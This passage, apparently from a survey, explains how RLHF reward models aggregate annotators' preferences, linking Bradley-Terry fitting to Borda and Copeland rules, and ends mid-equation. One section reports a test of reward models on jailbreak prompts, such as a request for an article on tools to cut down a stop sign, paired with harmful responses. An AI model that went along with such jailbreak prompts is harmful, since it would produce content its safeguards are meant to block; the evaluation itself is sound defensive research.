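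The table compares these systems with InstructGPT. The Thurstone-Mosteller model in two rows works like Bradley-Terry but uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic function.

| Decision | Who made comparisons | Models of preference | Role of voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority for kidneys (Freedman and colleagues) | 289 online workers | One Bradley-Terry model for everyone | None |
| Car accidents (Noothigattu and colleagues) | 1.3 million website visitors | One Thurstone-Mosteller model per person, then a summary | A voting rule chooses an outcome from the summary |
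| Food donations (Lee and colleagues) | Stakeholders of a nonprofit | One Thurstone-Mosteller model per person | Borda count combines the models' rankings |
| Answers to instructions (Ouyang and colleagues) | About 40 contractors | One reward model for everyone | None |

InstructGPT most resembles the kidney study, which also pooled everyone's answers and held no vote. Lee and colleagues could build a separate model for each stakeholder because there were few of them and each answered many questions about the same kind of decision. InstructGPT's contractors ranked responses to thousands of different prompts, so a separate model for each contractor would have had far less data to learn from.

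Other authors wrote about social choice and AI in more general terms. Mahendra Prasad's "Social Choice and the Value Alignment Problem" appeared in 2018 and Seth Baum's "Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence" in 2020. That same year, the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch included computational social choice in an essay on research areas relevant to existential safety. "What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?" (2020), which examines a school-assignment algorithm, criticizes the whole approach, arguing that collecting and aggregating individual preferences is not enough to govern an algorithm democratically. People who vote on a set of options may have had no influence over what the options are. RLHF annotators are in this position whenever they dislike both of the model's answers.

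Researchers were still applying voting theory to much the same decisions in June 2022, a few months after the InstructGPT paper. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) extends the Moral Machine work. It lists four intended uses, none of them chatbots: cars with failed brakes, kidney exchange, help with judicial deliberation and, more controversially, governments that use AI to improve their legitimacy.

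### The axioms of pooled comparisons

One of these early papers applies almost directly to reward models. In *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020), Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia treated fitting a Bradley-Terry or similar model as an aggregation rule that takes a set of comparisons and ranks the options by fitted utility. They asked which axioms this rule satisfies. They also noted that such models originally described a single person who perceives utilities imprecisely. Pooling comparisons from many people assumes that one model fits them all, which they called a "leap of faith".

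Two of their results are reassuring. The first is unanimity, or Pareto efficiency. If A beats B more often than it loses to B, and also does better than B against every other option, then A's fitted utility is at least as high as B's. The second is monotonicity. An extra comparison in which A beats B can only raise A relative to every other option and lower B, so annotators who prefer A never harm it by reporting that preference. Both results assume that the fitting procedure can set each option's utility independently.

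However, the rule does not always follow the majority. Suppose that A beats B in three of five comparisons, A beats C in three of five, and B beats C in ten of eleven. The majorities form a consistent ranking, ABC. But Bradley-Terry fitting gives A a utility of 0, B about 0.32 and C about −1.26, so B comes first. B's ten victories over C place B far above C, while A's narrow win over C keeps A closer to C. B therefore ends up ahead of A, even though A won most of their comparisons.

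Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia also estimated how common this is. They considered three options with a consistent majority ranking and drew each winner's share of the comparisons at random between 50 and 100 percent. Bradley-Terry fitting departed from the majority ranking in 16.6 percent of these datasets, and Thurstone-Mosteller fitting in 17.8 percent.

The Bradley-Terry figure is what the result of Anderson and colleagues would predict. Let $p$ be A's share of the comparisons with B, $q$ A's share of those with C, and $r$ B's share of those with C. If each pair comes up equally often, Borda count places B above A when

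$$r > 2p + q - 1$$

and C above B when

$$p > q + 2r - 1$$

Each condition holds in one twelfth of the possible datasets, and the two cannot both hold at once. Borda count therefore differs from the majority ranking in exactly one sixth of the datasets, or 16.7 percent. The 2020 paper's main text reports the simulated frequency but does not connect it to Borda count.

Model fitting also violates an axiom called separability, which requires that if two datasets each rank A above C, the combined dataset does so too. Suppose A beats C by 6 to 4 in each of two batches of labels, while C beats B by 100 to 1 in the first batch and B beats A by 100 to 1 in the second. A model fitted to either batch alone ranks A above C, but a model fitted to both ranks C first, B second and A last, because the 200 labels in which C beat B or B beat A outweigh the narrow preference for A over C. A developer who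 adds a new batch of labels can therefore reverse a conclusion that the old and new batches both support.

Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia did not regard such cases as pathological, and thought their results on the whole supported using these models in collective decisions. That view is reasonable for the last example, where the combined labels strongly favor CBA, but harder to accept for the earlier one, where a majority preferred A to each of the other options. They had in mind applications to kidneys, cars and food donations, and none of the 19 works they cite is about RLHF.

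### From October 2023 to April 2024

Abhilash Mishra's "AI Alignment and Social Choice" (October 2023) applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick's *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) listed the unproven assumptions behind reward models, including the assumption that a single model can represent the preferences of many users. It also noted that social choice theory's impossibility theorems rule out satisfying every fairness criterion at once. In December 2023, researchers met in Berkeley, California, for a workshop on Social Choice for AI Ethics and Safety. The position paper by Conitzer and colleagues (April 2024) drew on the workshop's discussions.

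Developers can learn less from Arrow's theorem than its fame suggests. A reward model always produces a ranking, and pooling makes no annotator a dictator, so the model must violate unanimity or independence for some set of preferences. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia had already found that fitting respects unanimity when each option has its own utility, so in that case independence must fail. A few months after the Berkeley workshop, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) examined whether unanimity still holds when the reward model is less flexible, in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. By June 2026 there was enough work on the subject for Halpern and colleagues to survey it.

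Of the position paper's twelve authors, four worked in computer science departments, four in philosophy departments, two at the AI research organizations EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI, and one at a climate research institute. The twelfth, William Zwicker, was a mathematician whose second post, at a center for advanced economic studies in Istanbul, was the only economics affiliation on the list. None of the twelve listed an economics department, although Arrow and Sen were both economists.

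Several newcomers to RLHF had worked on the earlier systems and brought similar methods with them. Ariel Procaccia co-wrote the Moral Machine, food donation and axioms papers, the paper by Ge and colleagues, and the 2026 survey. Conitzer and Rachel Freedman had worked together on kidney exchange before writing the position paper.

Economists have since taken up the subject too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) has a chapter on RLHF and alignment, with sections on social choice, revealed-preference tests, and mechanism design. Revealed-preference tests check whether someone's choices are consistent with a stable set of preferences. Mechanism design is the study of rules that give people good reason to report their preferences truthfully.

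### An explicit aggregation step

In a position paper, Conitzer and colleagues argue that RLHF already aggregates preferences, but in a way that is opaque or flawed. Developers who collect conflicting labels have to decide whom to ask, what form the answers should take and how to combine them. Social choice theorists have studied these questions for decades, so developers who ignore their work risk repeating known mistakes. Conitzer and colleagues predict that using this work would make the system fairer, feedback on questions of fact more accurate, and public acceptance wider.

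None of the three is guaranteed. A voting rule cannot make the system fair to people who were never consulted. Pooling judgments improves accuracy only if the judges' errors are sufficiently independent. Ziegler and colleagues' annotators rewarded copied text, which gives some reason to doubt that independence. *WeBuildAI* provides some evidence of acceptance, but its participants all belonged to one local network and had each helped to build a model.

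The position paper's main technical proposal is reinforcement learning from collective human feedback (RLCHF), which adds a step dedicated to aggregation. In the simplest version, a jury of annotators replaces the single annotator, and each member ranks the same answers to a prompt. The developer chooses an aggregation rule to combine these rankings into one collective ranking, which is used to train the reward model.

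If the earlier group of 23 annotators were the jury, the developer would have to choose openly among rules that put different answers first. Instant runoff could be one of these rules, since the jury supplies complete rankings. The drawback is cost, because a jury of five means paying for five times as many rankings.

A collective ranking can also hide more disagreement than pooled labels do. If 70 of 100 jurors prefer one answer and 30 the other, pooled labels lead to a reward gap of about 0.85. The collective ranking places the first answer above the second, just as it would if the jury were unanimous. If the reward model is trained only on this ranking and its two rewards are unconstrained, a larger gap always fits the data better, so no finite gap is optimal. The policy could then stop giving the minority's answer altogether. The 30 jurors may therefore be worse off than under pooled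 labels, even though the developer chose the rule openly.

A second version of RLCHF aggregates later and uses ratings. The developer trains a model to predict how a particular person would rate an answer, given a description of that person. The developer then draws a sample of descriptions that represents everyone the system affects, predicts each person's rating and combines the ratings into a reward:

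$$r(x,y) = W\big(\psi(x,f_1,y),\,\ldots,\,\psi(x,f_N,y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $f_i$ the description of person $i$, $\psi$ the model that predicts ratings, and $W$ the aggregation rule. Suppose three people would rate one answer 9, 9 and 0, and another 5, 5 and 5. The first answer scores higher if $W$ is the average (6 to 5), but the second scores higher if $W$ is the lowest rating (5 to 0). Conitzer and colleagues point out that without the descriptions, $\psi$ becomes the standard reward model.

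This version needs no jury for each prompt, and it can correct for annotators who do not resemble the public. But for a group with few annotators, the predicted ratings would be largely guesswork, and people with the same description can still disagree. It also requires that one person's 9 mean the same as another's, which Arrow refused to assume.

Conitzer and colleagues also sketch methods that don't use the reward. Simulated people could vote on candidate answers to each training prompt, and the language model would learn to imitate the winners. Or the developer could skip this training and hold a simulated election every time a user asks something. With 20 candidate answers and 1,000 simulated voters, each reply would require 20,000 predicted ratings. In a variation inspired by *Constitutional AI*, the voters are ethical principles instead of people, and each principle ranks the answers.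 The position paper tests none of these proposals.

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig), also published in April 2024, focuses more on how RLHF differs from an election. Election theorists usually assume that every voter ranks a fixed list of candidates, but a reward model has to score prompts and answers that no annotator has seen. Dai and Fleisig therefore represent each prompt-answer pair as a list of numerical features. In their model, each voter has a weight for each feature, and the voters are a sample from a larger population.

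They then restate familiar axioms in these terms. Their version of unanimity requires the reward model to score one text above another by more than some margin if every member of the population does, including those who never voted. Their version of Condorcet consistency is less successful because they mean it to express majority preference but define it by the population's average score. If two people score text A one point above text B and a third scores it three points below, a majority prefers A but the average favors B. A reward model that follows the definition would therefore score B higher.

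The two papers also differ on which parts of the theory matter. Conitzer and colleagues worry that annotators will misreport their preferences to influence the outcome. Dai and Fleisig consider this less pressing when there are very many alternatives and the outcome is a scoring function. They place more emphasis on distortion, which measures how much welfare a rule can lose because it lacks information about people's utilities. They also warn against reading Arrow's theorem as proof that public input cannot work, since which axioms are desirable depends on the decision.

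### Explanations for the delay

Researchers in this area often mention the distance between their communities. Conitzer and colleagues describe the fields their proposal draws on as "so far mostly disjoint communities". Computational social choice has had its own workshop every two years since 2006. Many researchers in the field belong to the wider AI community, but few had worked on the alignment of modern AI systems.

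One of the four NeurIPS referees for *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (2020) liked the paper but thought it "not that closely related to the NeurIPS community". Another praised it for connecting voting theory with random utility models, which include the Bradley-Terry model, and said the two literatures were closely related but seldom interact.

Yet NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, accepted the paper. In the same year it accepted the paper by Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a language model with the kind of procedure whose axioms the first paper analyzed, fitting a Bradley-Terry reward model to pooled comparisons of summaries. NeurIPS had also published work on voting axioms for statistical models in 2014. Separate venues therefore cannot fully explain the delay. Researchers could attend the same conference and still not see that they were working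 on the same problem.

Another explanation is that annotators agreed well enough on the first tasks. Halpern and colleagues observe that treating annotators as interchangeable worked well where they largely agreed. Dai and Fleisig say that RLHF researchers focused almost entirely on generalizing from known preferences to new outputs, which is reasonable if people do not seriously disagree. This explanation fits the robotics and Atari experiments of 2017, where the task usually had a score. It fits the language work less well, since Ziegler and colleagues' annotators often disagreed, and the higher agreement in later projects came from annotators OpenAI had screened and trained. By 2019 researchers had evidence of disagreement, but they still had to decide whether to treat it as error or as a conflict of preferences.

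The comparison model made it easy to treat disagreement between people as error. Lambert and colleagues trace RLHF's pairwise labels to the Bradley-Terry model from statistics, which resembles the psychologist Louis Thurstone's 1927 "Law of Comparative Judgment". Both models describe a single person, so any inconsistency between two labels looks like noise, even if two different people supplied them. But the model cannot have prevented anyone from thinking about voting, because researchers who worked on kidney exchange, self-driving cars and food donations used the same family of models, and some of them questioned pooling different people's answers. Those researchers had a background in social choice, which RLHF's developers mostly lacked.

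The developers of RLHF also inherited the idea that a system should serve a single person. According to Lambert and colleagues, reinforcement learning took its optimization methods from control theory, where an engineer has a definite goal, and its idea of utility from theories of individual choice. Later alignment research borrowed the principal-agent problem from economics, in which one party acts on another's behalf. Christiano and colleagues' "human overseer" fits this model, even though several contractors did the overseeing. Rawat similarly contrasts economists, who put most of their effort into identifying people's objectives, with engineers, who usually take the objective as given and look for the best way to pursue it.

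Alignment researchers knew that an AI system could have more than one principal. Lambert and colleagues cite work from 2020 on AI systems that serve several people. They also quote a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues, which set out a research program for training AI systems with learned rewards and described the approach as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm". On this view, a developer can build the method first and leave the choice of preferences to whoever uses it. Lambert and colleagues accept, citing Prasad and Baum, that the organization deploying a system is responsible for whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them. The 2018 statement is good evidence that some researchers set the question aside deliberately. But the method is less neutral than they supposed, because it applies an aggregation rule even when the developer hasn't chosen one.

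Timing may also explain the delay. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, no product trained with RLHF had a large public audience that might object to its values. Mishra's paper came eleven months after the release, and the Berkeley workshop came thirteen months after it. None of the participants says that ChatGPT's success led them to apply voting theory, and the order of events does not prove that it did. Earlier projects offer some support for this explanation, however. Social choice researchers paid no attention to text summaries but worked on kidney exchanges and food charities, whose decisions already affected identifiable people with competing claims. In 2020 Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia justified their study of axioms by noting that nonprofits and governments were beginning to use such systems.

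Outsiders would also have had little to study. According to Lambert and colleagues, developers had not historically released their reward models or evaluated them rigorously, and as late as 2023 they did not always document how they collected and calibrated their labels. Outsiders could still prove theorems about Bradley-Terry fitting, as the 2020 paper shows, but they would have found it hard to check whether a theorem described the reward model behind any actual product.

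## Which voting rule the standard reward model applies

A Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by Borda count if each answer can have its own reward and the data include the whole population's preferences between every pair of answers. Real training data never meet these conditions exactly. When developers collect one label per comparison, or reduce several labels to a majority vote, the same loss can produce the Copeland ranking instead.

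### Why the rewards follow Borda count

Take one prompt and a finite set of candidate answers. Let $P(y \succ z)$ be the share of the population that prefers answer $y$ to answer $z$, and count an answer's comparison with itself as half a win. Let $Q$ be the distribution from which the developer samples answers to compare. The Borda count of $y$ is the chance that a random person prefers it to a random opponent:

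$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

If $Q$ makes all candidates equally likely, this ranks them exactly as the points system does. With the population's preferences known, the logistic loss for this prompt becomes

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim Q}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

The shortest proof is the one that Halpern and colleagues give, and it has three steps. Start by changing the reward of a single answer $y$ while holding the others fixed. Raising $r(y)$ lowers the loss on comparisons that $y$ won and increases it on those it lost. Adding the two effects gives

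$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial r(y)} = Q(y)\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P(y\succ z)\big]$$

At the minimum this derivative is zero for every answer that the developer might sample, so

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

The left side is the answer's actual average win rate, and the right side is the win rate that the rewards predict. Zermelo found this condition for tournaments in 1929. It constrains only the averages, so the model may predict any given contest wrongly as long as the errors cancel in each answer's average.

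The predicted win rate of an answer with reward $t$ is $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}[\sigma(t-r(z))]$. This function is the same for every answer and always rises with $t$. Since $B(y) = f(r(y))$, one answer has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda count.

The argument needs the loss to reach its minimum at finite rewards, which doesn't happen if, for example, everyone prefers A to every other answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, therefore add a small penalty, $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y r(y)^2$, which keeps the rewards finite. The penalty adds a term to the predicted win rate, and both rise with the reward, so the ranking is still Borda's.

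The earlier group of 23 annotators gave C 25 Borda points, B 24 and A 20. If the developer compares all pairs equally often, the fitted rewards, centred on zero, are about −0.17 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.12 for C. These rewards match every answer's average while getting all three contests wrong:

| Contest | Predicted share | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| C preferred to A | 57% | 65% |
| B preferred to A | 56% | 48% |
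| C preferred to B | 51% | 43% |

The model predicts the wrong winner in two of the three contests, whereas the ranking B, C, A would have been wrong only about A's one-vote win over B.

Policy training turns these small gaps into large differences in probability. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives the three answers equally often, the trained policy gives C 62 percent of the time, B 35 percent and A 3 percent. Direct preference optimization leads to the same order if the policy can set each answer's probability freely. In that case, the answers with the highest Borda count have their probability raised by the largest factor.

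The reward model can also score another answer above the one that most people rank first, as Borda count did in the earlier example with five voters. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) applies the same pattern of preferences to colours. Three people rank blue, red, green and two rank red, green, blue, so Borda count puts red first. A reward model fitted to these preferences predicts that 58 percent of people would choose red over blue, but only 40 percent would.

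Whether this is a fault depends on what the developer wants from a collective choice. Halpern and colleagues say that Borda count favours broadly acceptable answers and ranks polarizing ones lower. That could suit a chatbot that gives everyone the same answer. The usual complaint is that it favours bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. A stronger complaint, in this example, is that red wins only because green is on the list, since blue beats red by 3 to 2 without it.

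Ge and colleagues note that Borda count does satisfy unanimity, a property that a reward model with fewer degrees of freedom can lose.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues arrived at the Borda result by studying a broader problem than voting. They use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input. Examples include the annotator's identity, the day of the week, momentary lapses in judgment, and the question the annotator was answering, if the developer mixes labels collected under different instructions. In all these cases the fitted reward has to average over the hidden context, and the theorem shows that it does so by Borda count.

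Their main example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most users come from high-income families and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. This helps the majority slightly, but low-income students may never learn how they could afford college.

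Suppose that 80 percent of users are high-income and lose 1 unit of utility when they see the information, while the other 20 percent gain 20 units. Showing it raises average utility by 3.2 units. But the labels record only that 80 percent of users prefer not to see it, so the fitted reward for showing it is about 1.4 points lower than for withholding it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues explain the difference by rewriting Borda count as an average of percentiles. An answer's percentile for one annotator is the share of all answers that this person likes less, and its Borda count is the average of these percentiles over annotators. An answer can't score above 100 percent with anyone, however badly that person needs it. Borda count therefore gives less weight to extreme preferences than average utility does, which hurts the low-income students. They warn that the opposite policy would cater to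 whoever has the most extreme preferences.

The two measures rank answers the same way if the random variation around average utility is independent and identically distributed across answers, as in the earlier theorem about self-driving cars, and a mild extra condition holds. The rankings can differ when some answers divide people more than others do.

A simulation by Siththaranjan and colleagues isolates this case. The alternatives are numbers $a$ between 0 and 1, and the hidden context is a coin flip. Below 0.8, the utility of $a$ is $a$. From 0.8 upwards it is $2a$ or zero, depending on the coin, so its average is still $a$. Average utility therefore ranks the alternatives in numerical order. The Borda count of an alternative below 0.8 is $a + 0.1$, which climbs to 0.9. At 0.8 it drops to 0.45, then rises to 0.55 at the top of the range. The alternatives with the highest average utility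 therefore have the same Borda counts as those between 0.35 and 0.45. A standard preference model trained on simulated comparisons learned utilities that closely followed the Borda count rather than average utility.

Their remedy is to learn a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single number. One version gives each answer $y$ a mean $\mu(y)$ and a standard deviation $s(y)$, and predicts that people prefer $y$ to $z$ with probability

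$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y)-\mu(z)}{\sqrt{s(y)^2+s(z)^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of evenly spaced scores. A wide distribution for an answer suggests that something hidden strongly affects how people judge it. More data would not make the spread vanish, because it represents disagreement rather than a shortage of labels.

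Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this distributional preference learning on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. A reward model trained on both sets has no record of which question each annotator answered, so that question is hidden context. They then took jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response, and paired a safe response with a harmful one for each. The jailbreak rate below is how often a reward model scored the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often, on ordinary prompts, it gave the higher score to the response that annotators judged more helpful.

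| Reward model | Training labels | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, risk-averse | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, risk-averse | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

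The risk-averse models judge a response by the 1st percentile of its score distribution. In one example, the prompt asks for an encyclopedia article on the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The harmful response has a higher average score than the refusal, but its scores are more spread out because it is both helpful and harmful, so its 1st-percentile score is lower.

Without risk aversion, both models that learned distributions preferred the harmful response more often than the standard model did. The method that cut the jailbreak rate from 25.1 to 13.4 percent also lowered helpfulness accuracy by two points. Siththaranjan and colleagues did not train a chatbot on these reward models, so the effect on a policy remains a prediction. In this dataset, a developer could have avoided the problem by keeping the two kinds of label separate. The method is more useful when nobody recorded the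 context, for instance when annotators interpret the same instructions differently.

The distributions did show that hidden context affected the scores. The researchers calculated the share of variation in scores that came from differences between responses rather than from hidden context. For the mean-and-deviation model, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness labels, 0.77 on the harmlessness labels, and 0.53 on the two combined.

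### When each comparison has one label

The Borda theorem assumes that the data contain the share of people who prefer each answer, but most comparisons in RLHF have had a single label. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that these single labels explain why RLHF works well in practice despite violating so many axioms. They prove that if at most one annotator labels each pair, the fitted rewards put a Condorcet winner first whenever there is one, and reproduce the majority ranking whenever the pairwise majorities form a consistent ranking.

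The Copeland theorem is consistent with the Borda theorem because the two rules rank answers identically when every pair has one label. The recorded share for each contest is then either 0 or 1, so an answer's average win rate, which determines its Borda rank, is the fraction of contests it won, which is its Copeland score. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports both theorems, each with its own assumption. An earlier paper, *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), had called reward-based RLHF "akin to computing Copeland Winners", which is correct for binary labels but not for pooled ones.

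The same thing happens if several people label each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice. Xiao and colleagues recommend this for developers who can afford several labels per comparison, and Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent deployments already do it. For the five people choosing a colour, this method puts blue first.

"Majority" means different things in these two cases. When one annotator labels a pair, the majority of the recorded labels is that annotator's opinion. If the population splits 60 to 40, the label will go against the population's majority 40 percent of the time, and the reward model will reproduce the mistake. The next table applies each way of collecting labels to the 23 annotators, assuming that every answer has its own reward. The percentages are the chances that an answer comes first.

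| Labels collected for the prompt | Rule the rewards follow | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|
| Every annotator labels every pair | Borda count | C |
| The majority's choice replaces individual labels | Copeland rule | Three-way tie |
| A randomly chosen annotator labels each pair | Copeland rule on the recorded labels | C 28%, B 27%, A 18%, tie 26% |
| One randomly chosen annotator ranks all the answers | That annotator's ranking | B 39%, A 35%, C 26% |

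The last row is closest to InstructGPT, where a single contractor ranked all the answers for most prompts. With only one ranking, a prompt has no conflicting preferences for a voting rule to resolve, so Xiao and colleagues' result holds trivially.

Conflict between labels reappears when the reward model generalizes across prompts. Suppose a thousand prompts pose the choice between A, B and C in different words, and a randomly chosen annotator labels each pair. If the reward model recognizes the three kinds of answer and gives each kind the same score on every prompt, it is effectively trained on data in which C is preferred to A about 65 percent of the time. Its rewards are then almost the same as if all 23 people had labeled every pair, so it ranks the answers by Borda count. If it instead memorizes each prompt separately, its rewards follow the individual labels. Large reward models presumably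 do some of both, but no theorem establishes the proportion.

The jailbreak experiment is some evidence for pooling across prompts. The combined model scored responses to the jailbreak prompts based on labels from other conversations. Its jailbreak rate fell between those of the models trained on helpfulness or harmlessness alone, as expected if it had averaged the two kinds of label. Xiao and colleagues' theorem is correct for the data it describes, but as an explanation of RLHF's success it leaves out generalization, which is the reason for training a reward model. High agreement among screened annotators would explain the same success more simply.

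Their guarantee also applies less often as the number of answers grows. Xiao and colleagues cite their group's earlier result that with only three annotators, the probability of a Condorcet cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers increases. A cycle rules out a consistent majority ranking, although there may still be a Condorcet winner. Cycles can also make it impossible to respect every unanimous preference. Xiao and colleagues count a preference as unanimous if all the recorded comparisons of two answers agree, so with one label per pair, every preference is unanimous. If three of these labels form a cycle, no ranking can respect all three.

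Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour of single-label RLHF "largely incidental", because developers collect only one label per comparison to save money. Taking a majority vote over several labels would produce this behaviour by design, but it would also hide how divided people were, as a jury's collective ranking does.

They also question whether a language model should pick winners at all, since it produces a distribution over answers. They suggest that if three people prefer one answer and two prefer another, the model should give the first 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent. For larger groups with conflicting rankings, they propose splitting people into subgroups that can each be represented by one reward, finding each subgroup's ideal distribution, and averaging these distributions weighted by subgroup size. In practice this comes close to giving each answer its share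 of first places. For the 23 annotators, those shares would be 35 percent for A, 39 percent for B and 26 percent for C. Converting the Borda-ordered rewards directly into probabilities instead gives 28 percent for A, 35 percent for B and 37 percent for C.

A developer could not reach this target from anonymous comparisons by changing only the loss, because first-place votes can change while every head-to-head tally stays the same, as in the earlier example of switching four ballots. The developer would need either to ask annotators for their favourite among all the answers or to record who supplied each label.

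### Losses designed for other rules

If the logistic loss implies one voting rule, a different loss might imply another. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) try to design losses for two majority-based rules, Copeland and Kemeny. The Kemeny rule chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual comparisons. For the 23 annotators, that ranking is B, C, A, which contradicts 30 of the 69 comparisons, while the Borda ranking contradicts 33.

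Counting contradictions is a poor training signal, because the count stays constant as the rewards change slightly and then jumps when two answers swap places. An and colleagues smooth it. Let $\Delta$ be the reward of the answer the annotator preferred minus the reward of the other. The logistic loss and their "Soft Kemeny" loss for one comparison are

$$\log\big(1+e^{-\Delta/\tau}\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma\big(-\Delta/\tau\big)$$

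where a smaller temperature $\tau$ makes the curves steeper. If the model contradicts an annotator, the logistic loss keeps growing as the gap widens, so it matters how far apart the two rewards are. The Soft Kemeny loss can never exceed 1. As $\tau$ approaches zero it becomes 1 for a contradicted comparison and 0 for a respected one, and An and colleagues prove that the best rewards then give the Kemeny ranking, or the closest to it that the reward model can represent.

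Their "Soft Copeland" loss is

$$-\tanh\!\Big[\kappa\big(\sigma(\Delta/\tau)-\tfrac12\big)\Big] + \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta^2$$

where $\kappa$ controls how quickly the loss levels off and the last term keeps the gaps finite. For a single pair of answers, An and colleagues prove that the minimum puts the majority's choice ahead. They also note that the logistic loss does the same for a single pair, so this cannot be what separates the two rules. Their second theorem counts wins according to rewards that the model has already learned, which does not show that learning produces the Copeland order.

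Despite its name, a very steep Soft Copeland loss with a weak penalty behaves like the Kemeny rule, not the Copeland rule. Each comparison that the model's ranking respects adds −1 to the loss, and each one it contradicts adds +1, so minimizing the loss minimizes the number of contradicted comparisons. For the 23 annotators, the loss would select the ranking B, C, A, whereas the Copeland rule produces a tie. Both rules choose the Condorcet winner when there is one, so the loss still favours majorities.

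An and colleagues tested the losses on artificial preferences over five, seven or nine alternatives, with a separate reward for each alternative. The logistic loss often failed to choose the Condorcet winner when the preferences came from a mix of groups with different utilities. Soft Kemeny always chose it in these tests and came closest to the Kemeny ranking. Soft Copeland chose it when the majorities were stable but was sensitive to near-ties.

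Such tests do not show whether these losses would work in a large reward model. An and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study sampling noise or the later training of a policy. The Soft Kemeny loss is insensitive to the size of a gap because of its flat shape, but that shape also weakens its corrections. If the model ranks two answers in the wrong order by a gap of $10\tau$, the logistic loss pushes about 22,000 times harder than the Soft Kemeny loss to fix the mistake. Lowering the temperature brings the loss closer to the Kemeny rule but makes more pairs hard to correct. In a wider review, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, An and Du (2026) warn that axioms built into training as soft constraints may fail silently.

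### Clones

The winner under Borda count can also depend on how many versions of an answer are on the list. Suppose 60 voters prefer A to B and 40 prefer B to A, so A wins. Now add B′, a copy of B with a spelling mistake, which everyone ranks just below B. If a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none, B now beats A by 140 points to 120.

| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against B′ | Borda points |
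|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| B′ | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

B now wins, although no voter has changed their mind about A and B. B gains 100 pairwise wins against the extra answer. The colour example works the same way, since everyone ranks green just below red.

Clones can change the result even if people see no difference between them. Among the 23 annotators, C has the most Borda points. If we add C′, a paraphrase of C, and annotators split evenly between the two, B has 37 points, C and C′ have 36.5 each, and A has 28. B overtakes C because it does well against C and is now compared with two versions of it. Keeping only majority labels doesn't solve this. A would win the first example, but in the second, adding C′ would still turn a three-way tie into a win for B.

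Nicolaus Tideman introduced independence of clones as an axiom for elections in 1987. Clones are far more common among language model outputs than in elections, because models tend to produce the same few answers in many wordings. The number of wordings changes the distribution $Q$ of opponents in the Borda theorem. Halpern and colleagues point out that the learned reward can then depend on how often the model generated an answer, and not only on what people prefer. Developers can remove exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to detect.

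Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt the axiom to reward learning. They treat answers as points in a space where similar answers are close together. Let $r$ be the reward learned from a set of answers, and $r'$ the reward learned after adding a new answer $y'$ close to an existing answer $y$. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that whenever $y'$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of $y$,

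$$|r'(y)-r'(y')| \le \delta \quad\text{and}\quad |r'(z)-r(z)| \le \delta \;\text{ for every original answer } z$$

The clone must receive almost the same reward as the original, and adding it must leave all the old rewards almost unchanged. This condition is stricter than the election axiom, which concerns only the winner. Procaccia and colleagues require the stricter condition only when the recorded shares match the population's true preferences, so that random sampling error does not count as a failure. They prove that even in that case the standard logistic loss is not robust.

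Their solution gives less weight to answers in crowded regions. The weight $w(y)$ is the share of the whole space that lies closer to $y$ than to any other answer in the dataset, and the weights add up to one. The new loss is

$$-\sum_{y\ne z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y\succ z)\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_y w(y)\,r(y)^2$$

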